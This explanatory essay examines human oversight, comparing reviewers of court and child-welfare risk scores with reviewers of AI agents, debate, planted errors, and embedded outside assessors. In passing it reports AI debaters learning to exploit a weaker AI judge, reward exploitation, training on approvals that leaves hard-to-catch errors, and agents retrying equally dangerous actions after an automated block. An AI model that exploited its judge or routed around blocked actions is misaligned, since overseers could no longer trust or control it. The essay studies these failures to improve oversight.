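Rahman and colleagues' data show why a single adviser helped so little. People who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one about 75% of the time when the adviser was right, but people who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser was wrong. Debate made this second kind of switch less common, at least among people with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

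The improvement in Carro and colleagues' experiment looks larger, but the people who saw debates started from a much lower level than those who had an adviser. The groups finished only nine points apart, which could easily be due to chance, since the published percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people. After reading a debate, people still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time.

Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other afterwards added nothing.

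Voting works best when people make different mistakes, and a shared AI critic could make their mistakes more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four reviewers based their ratings of a research paper on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are similar, but the first set of ratings is much closer together. With only four people and one paper, that could be a coincidence. Still, an organisation that used the same critic for everyone might mistake such agreement for independent confirmation.

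It is less clear how well these methods will work as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes research that used four games to represent oversight of a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Researchers have also started using debates to train models, which might reduce the problem that Wen and colleagues found. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which models trained with debate were less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than models given ordinary training with AI feedback. In another, by Wells and colleagues, training with debate improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judge was a weaker AI model, so the experiment doesn't show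 whether human judges would be harder to exploit.

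## Which findings about risk scores carry over to capable AI?

It is tempting to argue straight from courts and child welfare agencies to AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, come close to this when they cite Green in support of the point that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People who reviewed risk scores often failed to improve on them.
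2. They failed because of their position: they had little time, faced lopsided blame and seldom learned that they had been wrong.
3. People who review capable AI systems are in the same position.
4. So their reviews will often fail too.

The conclusion is probably true of many reviews, but the argument doesn't establish it. Officials' position explains only some of their failures, and capable AI changes the task in ways that matter just as much.

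### Did officials fail because of their position?

There is good evidence that reviewers often failed. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm, and they cite similar results from other professions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. But some reviewers succeeded, as in Allegheny County, so the first step holds only as a claim that reviewers often fail, not that they always do.

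Reviewers also failed in opposite ways. The median Kentucky judge overruled the lenient default most of the time, while Spanish police accepted nearly every score. Applying this record to AI agents requires knowing which mistake to expect. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit or an illness in a patient, where there is already a true answer that a person could in principle discover. Most research on algorithm aversion concerns prognostic tasks, such as forecasting sales or arrests, where every forecaster will make some mistakes.

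Checking a program or a command is closer to diagnosis than to forecasting, because the fault is either there or it isn't. Reviewers should therefore err mostly by accepting too much, which most judges did not do. The difference between diagnosis and forecasting is only a tendency, since the Spanish police defer to a forecast. Still, someone who knew only the American court studies might wrongly prepare for reviewers to resist the AI.

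The best evidence that position matters is Kentucky's 2011 law. It probably changed what judges could be blamed for, and their decisions changed even though the forecasts didn't. But position can't explain why 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm, because the other 90% worked in the same court and had the same reports. Other failures came from the tool itself. Pennsylvania's judges ignored a notice that told them almost nothing, and a more informative system might not have that problem.

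### What the two kinds of reviewer share

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the supposed similarities. The study asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming to write six small functions with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six programs were correct, two had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a fault that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

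They readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). When they left a hidden fault unfixed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

The workload problem carries over from risk scores and probably gets worse. A judge receives one score or notice per defendant. A person who checks generated text may have pages to read and no single right answer to compare them with. Agents also produce plans, commands and intermediate results, and Mitchell and colleagues say they do so faster than users can meaningfully review. According to Anthropic, developers who handle permission requests must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Its testers' refusals fell during long sessions, as one would expect if they had too much to check.

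Unequal blame carries over too, but it may push reviewers of AI toward approving commands. A bail judge risks a scandal by releasing someone. A developer who rejects a command immediately delays their own work, while one who approves it usually suffers nothing. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the person who wants an agent to finish a task must also decide when to stop it. A judge has no such personal interest in a defendant's release. The push toward approval is an inference from the reviewer's situation, since neither Anthropic's test nor the Python experiment varied the consequences of a wrong approval for the reviewer. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier research that found less automation bias among people who had to answer to others for their decisions.

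Developers, like judges, often get little feedback, and may not discover a hidden fault for months. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group that went without feedback. Participants' confidence predicted their success no better than before.

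Finding a fault also seemed to make people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous program had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Records of approval are as hard to interpret for AI agents as for risk scores, because a user can approve a command without reading it. Records of activity may not help much either. In the Python experiment, participants who fixed a hidden fault didn't type faster or move the cursor more than those who missed it. They spent a larger share of the time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the fault.

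Finally, reviewers of both kinds differ widely in skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

An employer may therefore find it easier to choose a good code reviewer than a good bail judge, since judges' experience didn't predict their results. But skilled people are also inconsistent. Sixteen of the 36 participants fixed one hidden fault and missed the other.

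The evidence on risk scores is closer to real work than the evidence on overseeing AI. Many of the risk score studies use years of actual decisions, whereas Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that research on overseeing AI mostly uses artificial checking tasks. People may be more careful with their own projects than with a researcher's exercise, but they may also be less careful when nobody is watching.

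### How capable AI changes the task

Officials who corrected a risk score usually had facts that the score left out. A capable AI system may instead know more than its reviewer, for example because it has read every file in a project and the reviewer has only skimmed them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises this as a basic objection to human oversight, arguing that developers build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts, so it is odd to expect those experts to correct them.

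The objection is less convincing when the question is what the user wants. A developer may know that a colleague still needs an old file, even if the agent understands the code far better. A reviewer's advantage in this kind of private information should last longer than an advantage in expertise, but it helps only with errors that conflict with the user's aims or circumstances, not with a subtle flaw in a calculation.

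Capable AI systems can also give reasons for their answers, which may help. Douglas County's caseworkers had to think up their own explanations for a score, and some of these were wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and found that people benefited more when the AI gave explanations. The explanations may not have caused the added benefit, because the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways.

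Experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that a good explanation for a wrong answer can do harm. Better presentation may also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt surer of themselves, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

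People sometimes abandon a correct judgement because they think an AI disagrees. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

A risk score doesn't adapt to the person who reviews it. Pennsylvania's table gives a 20-year-old the same points whatever the judge did with the last notice. But developers train AI systems partly on human approval. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such training leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An AI system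 doing research might, for instance, give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Tired reviewers approve fluent plans they haven't read, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then produces plans that are even easier to approve. This could happen without any AI system trying to deceive anyone. But nobody has shown that tired users' approvals have had this effect in a commercial product, and whether they would depends on how developers use those approvals.

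Reviewers of AI have one large advantage over judges, because they can test some of the AI's work immediately. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. They call it "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. When a computer can check every line of a proof, the reviewer doesn't need to judge whether the argument is sound. A judge can't check, when deciding, whether a defendant will be arrested within two years.

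But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, which is how the hidden faults in the Python experiment got through. Some of the most important AI work is also fuzzy. Suppose a company asks AI agents to assess whether its next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues note that later experiments expose many mistakes in science, but here the company might discover a mistake only after releasing the model. A reviewer of that assessment has a harder job than a judge with a risk score, because a wrong approval could do far more damage and the argument may be too complex to follow.

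### When errors are rare and grave

The test for useful review given earlier, *r* × *h* > (1 − *r*) × *f*, has to change for an agent that usually works well but could occasionally delete a company's records. If an error that gets through costs *M* and a false override costs *W*, review pays when

*r* × *h* × *M* > (1 − *r*) × *f* × *W*.

Suppose 0.1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, and the reviewer rejects 20% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, the reviewer stops 20 of the 100 dangerous ones and rejects 4,995 harmless ones. That is about 250 harmless actions rejected for each dangerous one stopped, so review is worthwhile only if allowing a dangerous action does more than about 250 times as much harm as rejecting a harmless one.

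The result depends heavily on *f*. In every row of this table, the reviewer stops 20 dangerous actions:

| Harmless actions rejected (*f*) | False overrides in 100,000 actions | How many times as costly a missed error must be |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 250 |
| 3% | 2,997 | 150 |
| 1% | 999 | 50 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 5 |

Catching more dangerous actions can't lower the threshold as far as reducing false overrides can. If the false override rate *f* stayed at 5%, a missed error would have to do about 50 times as much harm as a false override, even if the reviewer caught every dangerous action. A reviewer who caught only 20% of dangerous actions could reach the same threshold by cutting *f* to 1%.

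But the amount of danger that remains depends on *h*, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer rejects. If *h* is 20%, 80 of the 100 dangerous actions go ahead, no matter how few harmless ones the reviewer rejects. Review can therefore be well worth doing even when it leaves most of the danger in place.

How demanding a factor of 250 is depends on how much harm a false override does. If rejecting a harmless action ruins a day's work, a missed error has to ruin more than 250 days' work, or roughly a working year, to exceed the threshold. If the agent tries another way and the user loses two minutes, the threshold falls to a little over eight hours. Anthropic makes this point about its automated check, where a false alarm usually leads to one retry. A judge's wrongful detention of someone does more lasting harm, because releasing them later doesn't undo the days they spent in jail.

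Once retries are quick, reading the actions may take more time than the delays do. At ten seconds per action, reading 100,000 actions takes about 278 hours, or 14 hours for each dangerous action stopped. The two-minute delays raise that to about 22 hours per dangerous action. A company would easily accept that to save a customer database, but probably not to save a test file that anyone could recreate.

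Retries can also undo a correct rejection. If the agent then tries another equally dangerous action, the reviewer in this example has an 80% chance of approving it. If the agent does this after half of the correct rejections, review prevents only a little more than half as much harm as it would without these retries. Anthropic instructs its agent to look for a safer approach after the automated check blocks an action, and says the agent usually finds one or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

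So far, *h* and *f* have been fixed, but both may change as errors become rarer. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection. A reviewer looks for signs of a problem and decides how much evidence justifies stepping in, based partly on the perceived downsides of errors and interventions. A reviewer who requires more evidence raises fewer false alarms but misses more real problems.

People tend to do this when they search images for something rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their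 ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change.

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in screening than in a test where cancer was common.

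Suppose the same thing happens to the agent's reviewer, so that *h* falls from 20% to 10% and *f* from 5% to 1%. The threshold drops from 250 to 100, which makes review look more worthwhile, but 90 dangerous actions now get through, up from 80. An organisation that looked only at false alarms would think review had improved.

More feedback may not solve this. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned the result after every image, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Occasional summaries had no reliable effect, but all the evidence for this came from one publication. The improvement in the second half of the Python experiment also followed a summary, but a third of the programs had hidden faults, so faults were not rare.

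It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI agents. In most of the search experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and few experiments went below 1%. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated. But if as few as 0.1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, reviewers will probably do worse in ordinary work than in a test full of dangerous actions.

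### Will reviewers' successes shrink?

A pessimist can argue that the successes with risk scores are about as good as human review will get. Allegheny County's screeners had information the tool lacked, and the tool sometimes made large mistakes. The tool gave no arguments for its scores, and nobody had trained it to win the screeners' approval. As systems improve, they make fewer errors, reviewers have less information to add, and the remaining errors may be the hardest for people to see.

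Experiments on people working with AI partly support this. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds for review, human reviewers will add less as AI overtakes them, and will eventually make results worse. A 2026 analysis of generative AI by the same researchers also found that combinations did worse than the better partner alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

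These averages are not conclusive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the earlier analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. In the newer analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 results compared the combination with each partner working alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked samples of 30 papers. More importantly, average performance is a poor guide to rare disasters. A reviewer who makes a good system slightly less accurate overall may still be worth having if they stop it from destroying something irreplaceable.

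An optimist would reply that refusing a dangerous action is easier than forecasting a person's conduct. Virginia's sentencing forecasts did little better than a coin toss, and even a careful judge can't know what a defendant will do in two years. But a developer who sees an AI agent's command to delete the company's customer database only needs to understand what the command does and know that they didn't ask for it. They don't need to predict anything so uncertain or be a better programmer than the agent. If they refuse a command by mistake, the agent can usually try again.

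Anthropic's test suggests that the task is feasible but that people may not do it. The automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands, so most were recognisable, but the testers approved the great majority of them. The testers may have been inattentive or may not have understood the commands. Both problems differ from a forecast that nobody could get right, and an employer can do something about either.

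The optimist's case covers only errors that a reviewer can recognise from what is on the screen. A hidden fault in a program doesn't look dangerous, and an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each seem harmless. The pessimist is probably right that risk scores were easier to review than errors like these. But when a command is plainly dangerous, an attentive reviewer could probably do better than the court record suggests.

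A developer could test this by giving the same people work from a weaker and a stronger model, without saying which was which, and measuring what share of each model's own mistakes they caught. The pessimist would expect them to catch a smaller share of the stronger model's mistakes, while the optimist would expect little difference for commands that are plainly dangerous. Planting identical errors in both models' work wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the pessimist argues that a stronger model makes different mistakes.

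## What could repair or replace case-by-case human review?

If Green is right, ineffective review can do harm even when the reviewer never changes a decision. He argues that it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and then puts the blame for the system's mistakes on frontline staff.

### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief. He complained of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

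Almost any reviewer would improve on such a system because there are so many errors to catch. But even if officers rejected 90% of the wrong matches and kept every right one, they would keep four right matches and nearly ten wrong ones out of every 100, so about 70% of the matches they acted on would still be wrong. Green's remedy for an algorithm this bad is to improve it or stop using it.

Human review also lets an agency defend its algorithm in inconsistent ways. Green notes that Austria's public employment service justifies its algorithm as objective and precise, but calls it only a "second opinion" when critics point out its limits.

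*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this shift of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by taking the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early headlines blamed on human error. Operators did make the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full throughout.

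Not every reviewer is in this position. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, accept that people can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A developer who has to approve a hundred commands a day has the power to decide but probably not enough time.

### What the Wisconsin court asked of judges

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the rating when ruling out probation. His consecutive sentences added up to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

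He appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS keeps its method secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the tool. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes a score must carry written cautions, for example that the method is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

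The court concluded that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight", partly because the judge later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, but people are bad at judging what influenced them, and nobody had recorded a sentence before the judge saw the score. Justice Abrahamson, a member of the court, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

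Green objects that the cautions give judges contradictory advice, because the court praised risk scores as accurate and also warned that they might not be. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to put before a judge at all.

The cautions may also do very little. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested them on 878 Americans with jury experience, who made bail decisions in fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions, and people got no better at spotting who would reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made no real difference. With feedback, rewards for accuracy and strong graphic warnings added, people followed the advice less, but they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth. Judges might react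 differently, but these results are a reason to doubt that telling people to be careful would work.

### What an error count leaves out

Crootof and colleagues would say that this discussion judges reviewers too narrowly. They list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person involved, and correcting errors is only one. A person can also explain a decision to someone who wants to contest it, take legal responsibility, step in during an emergency or slow things down. Some people also think that letting a machine decide something as important as parole violates a person's dignity, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

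These are good reasons, but most of them require the reviewer to do some real work. If a clerk invents an explanation for an output they don't understand, the applicant learns nothing about how to contest it. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser 2019) distinguishes apparent from actual human involvement. A person who only appears to decide may comfort applicants, but it is hard to see how this respects their dignity.

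Concern for dignity therefore seems to favour a few thorough reviews over many hurried ones. An agency could automate routine decisions and offer a proper hearing to anyone who objects. Green worries that such appeals come after the harm and help only people who know how to ask.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked, and then took money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. Review may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of cases may have differed, and 44% is still a high error rate. To settle a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That should help, but it is the kind of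 remedy that Green distrusts.

The reasons apply only partly to AI agents. Someone should be responsible when an agent deletes a company's records, and someone should be able to stop it. But an agent's request to delete a temporary file affects nobody's dignity, so reviewing such requests has to be justified mainly by the errors it prevents.

### Choosing reviewers and testing them

Green says it is an open empirical question how far better design could improve human review. There is field evidence for choosing reviewers by their results. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, a judge's performance in one period predicted performance in the next, though experience did not. The study's figures imply that if the low-skill judges had followed the algorithm's ranking and the others had kept their discretion, overrides would have lowered misconduct by about 0.3 percentage points overall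 instead of raising it by 2.4. That estimate is probably optimistic, because some judges will have been classed as high-skill by luck. The study also didn't test this arrangement.

Measuring how well one reviewer catches errors also requires a lot of errors. If a reviewer catches 40% of errors, a test with 20 errors would measure that rate only to within about 21 percentage points either way, and a test with 100 errors to within about 10. If one in every thousand of an agent's actions is dangerous, the reviewer would have to review 100,000 actions to see 100 dangerous ones, and someone else would have to find the ones the reviewer missed.

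Planting known errors avoids both problems. In one study, researchers slipped mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's real screening work. In another, they showed dangerous commands to people using Anthropic's coding agent in a practice environment. Both studies measured how much reviewers missed, but neither tested whether planting errors regularly makes people more attentive.

Planting errors for reviewers to catch might help, since people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. But if 0.1% of real actions are dangerous, a company would have to plant about 19 dangerous actions for every thousand real ones for reviewers to see danger 2% of the time. Reviewers might then assume that any alarming command was a test. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or they test only whether the reviewer is paying attention. Child welfare agencies would have to use planted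 reports only in training, because a fictional report in the live queue would take staff away from real cases.

### Changing what reviewers know and when

An agency can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the output. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after making a preliminary decision. In the field, teams in Douglas County and screeners in Allegheny County both formed a view before they looked at the score, but neither county compared them with staff who saw the score first. In Douglas County the score then changed only two decisions, so people who have already made a decision may mostly defend it.

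Recording a judgement first is harder with long pieces of AI work, because a developer who had to write the program first would have no use for the agent. It might work instead for the developer to note beforehand which files the agent should need to change, then look closely at any others it changed.

Reviewers also need facts that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of an operation assuming that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can see that the estimate doesn't apply. Allegheny's screeners and the Colorado teams had this kind of advantage on the job, but no study of either group gave the extra facts to some staff and withheld them from others.

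Giving reviewers independent evidence, such as a family's original records or a log of an agent's actions that the agent can't edit, is probably safer than relying on the system's own explanation. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, and one in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its mistakes.

### Protecting people who override

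A reviewer who spots an error may still let it through. According to Sterz and colleagues, cited by Faas and colleagues, an effective overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in a fit state to work, and want to do the job properly. Fear of blame weakens that motivation.

Many agencies make it harder to override a risk tool than to agree with it. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag. Virginia limits how often pretrial officers may override, though officers have ways around the limit. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

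Kentucky's bail law is the best field evidence that protection from blame affects decisions. But it probably protected judges who followed a recommendation, not those who rejected one, and it doesn't show that protected overrides would be good ones. Some Virginia pretrial officers already override to avoid blame and don't need more encouragement. A fairer rule might require reviewers to explain a random sample of their agreements and overrides, and judge those decisions by what the reviewers knew at the time. Blame would then depend on how carefully they decided rather than on how the case turned out.

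### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Reviewers would have fewer right answers to spoil if they saw only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Take 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 5% of right ones. Suppose the system marks 200 outputs as uncertain, and these include 70 of the 100 errors:

| What the person reviews | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
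|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000 outputs | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| The 200 uncertain outputs | 28 | 6.5 | 78.5 |

The same person does harm when reviewing every case but helps when reviewing only a fifth of them. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts who checked an AI's marks also preferred to concentrate on borderline cases rather than check every answer.

The evidence for sending people only some of the cases is mostly experimental. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity*, people were more accurate than the AI only when its confidence was low. The Colorado trial offers some support from the field, because nearly all the benefit of the score came in complicated cases. But the teams there discussed every case, and nobody tested sending them only some.

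The weakness is that no one would see the 30 errors the system makes with high confidence. Allegheny's faulty software treated missing facts as zeros, so it probably would not have marked the results as uncertain. So someone also has to check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs.

### Making the agency prove its case first

Green would start earlier, with the decision to use an algorithm at all. In the first stage of his proposal, the agency has to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool, and Green would put police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well it has performed in open and rigorous tests:

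| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool. Green also suggests continued monitoring after adoption, for example to check whether overrides differ by race. The agency has to assume that human review doesn't work until it has shown otherwise.

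In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the City Council's approval after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use the existing procedure for new regulations, which requires them to publish a proposal and respond to comments.

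This would have raised useful questions before adoption. Pennsylvania, for example, might have discovered that its judges had no use for the notice. But public comment there could only weaken the tool, not block it, because state law required the Commission to adopt one. Green's second stage therefore needs to include the power to reject a tool.

Laboratory evidence may also be a poor guide to real work. In the Dutch experiments on stereotypes, members of the public followed advice selectively but civil servants didn't. Researchers needed a randomised trial with real families, not a laboratory study, to find that Colorado's tool seems to reduce children's injuries. Field trials can mislead too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) models judges whose response to an algorithm depends on how researchers design the trial. A sensible version of Green's rule would still let the public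 approve a limited trial before it approves the tool.

Institutions can continue to oversee a tool once it is in use. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone watches results across many cases and can redesign the system. They add a third layer, compliance oversight, to enforce laws and contracts. Someone looking at many of Allegheny's scores together might have found the software fault sooner by noticing that the same facts kept turning into zeros.

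### Assessors inside AI companies

A city council can debate a published report, but AI companies keep private much of the information outsiders would need to judge their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets a few outsiders see it. In October 2026, it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

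The terms of an outside review matter more than what it is called. Syzov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

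In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter more than a redaction if OpenAI releases a model before the findings are published.

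Unlike a person approving commands, these assessors can investigate incidents, compare many cases and ask whether the company's own reviewers catch anything. But they can't stop a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

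The October terms partly address this criticism, because a company that has given up its veto will find it harder to hide a bad report. They don't address the point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank doesn't choose its regulator or set the terms of access. The public also doesn't get to approve anything, whereas it would in Green's second stage.

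### A proof that nobody had to read

For a few tasks, people can trust an AI's work without reviewing it or relying on anyone who has. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so someone reading a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 23 years to finish it.

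Nobody had to check the proof's steps by hand, because it is written in Lean, a formal language in which every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. A computer checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result with his own computer checks.

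A proof checker avoids most of the problems with human reviewers. It applies the same rules to every line, and neither fear of blame nor a persuasive argument for a false step can affect the result. People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, but that means reading only a tiny part of the whole.

The method works because mathematicians can state exactly what a proof must establish, which is possible for few other tasks. A court could state a rule such as "release anyone with less than a 20% chance of a new arrest", but nobody can prove what a particular defendant's chance is. With a new AI model, people don't even agree on what "safe enough to release" means. In software, proof can cover part of the task. A programmer can prove that a command deletes exactly the branches it names, but not that a user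 who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" meant to include the ones on the shared server.

Exact checks can still take over parts of a reviewer's job. Researchers found Allegheny's wrong scores by recalculating them from the correct data, and a program could probably have done the same every night. The county would then have found the fault within days, and the screeners could have spent their time deciding whether the caller's story warranted a visit, which no program could decide for them.
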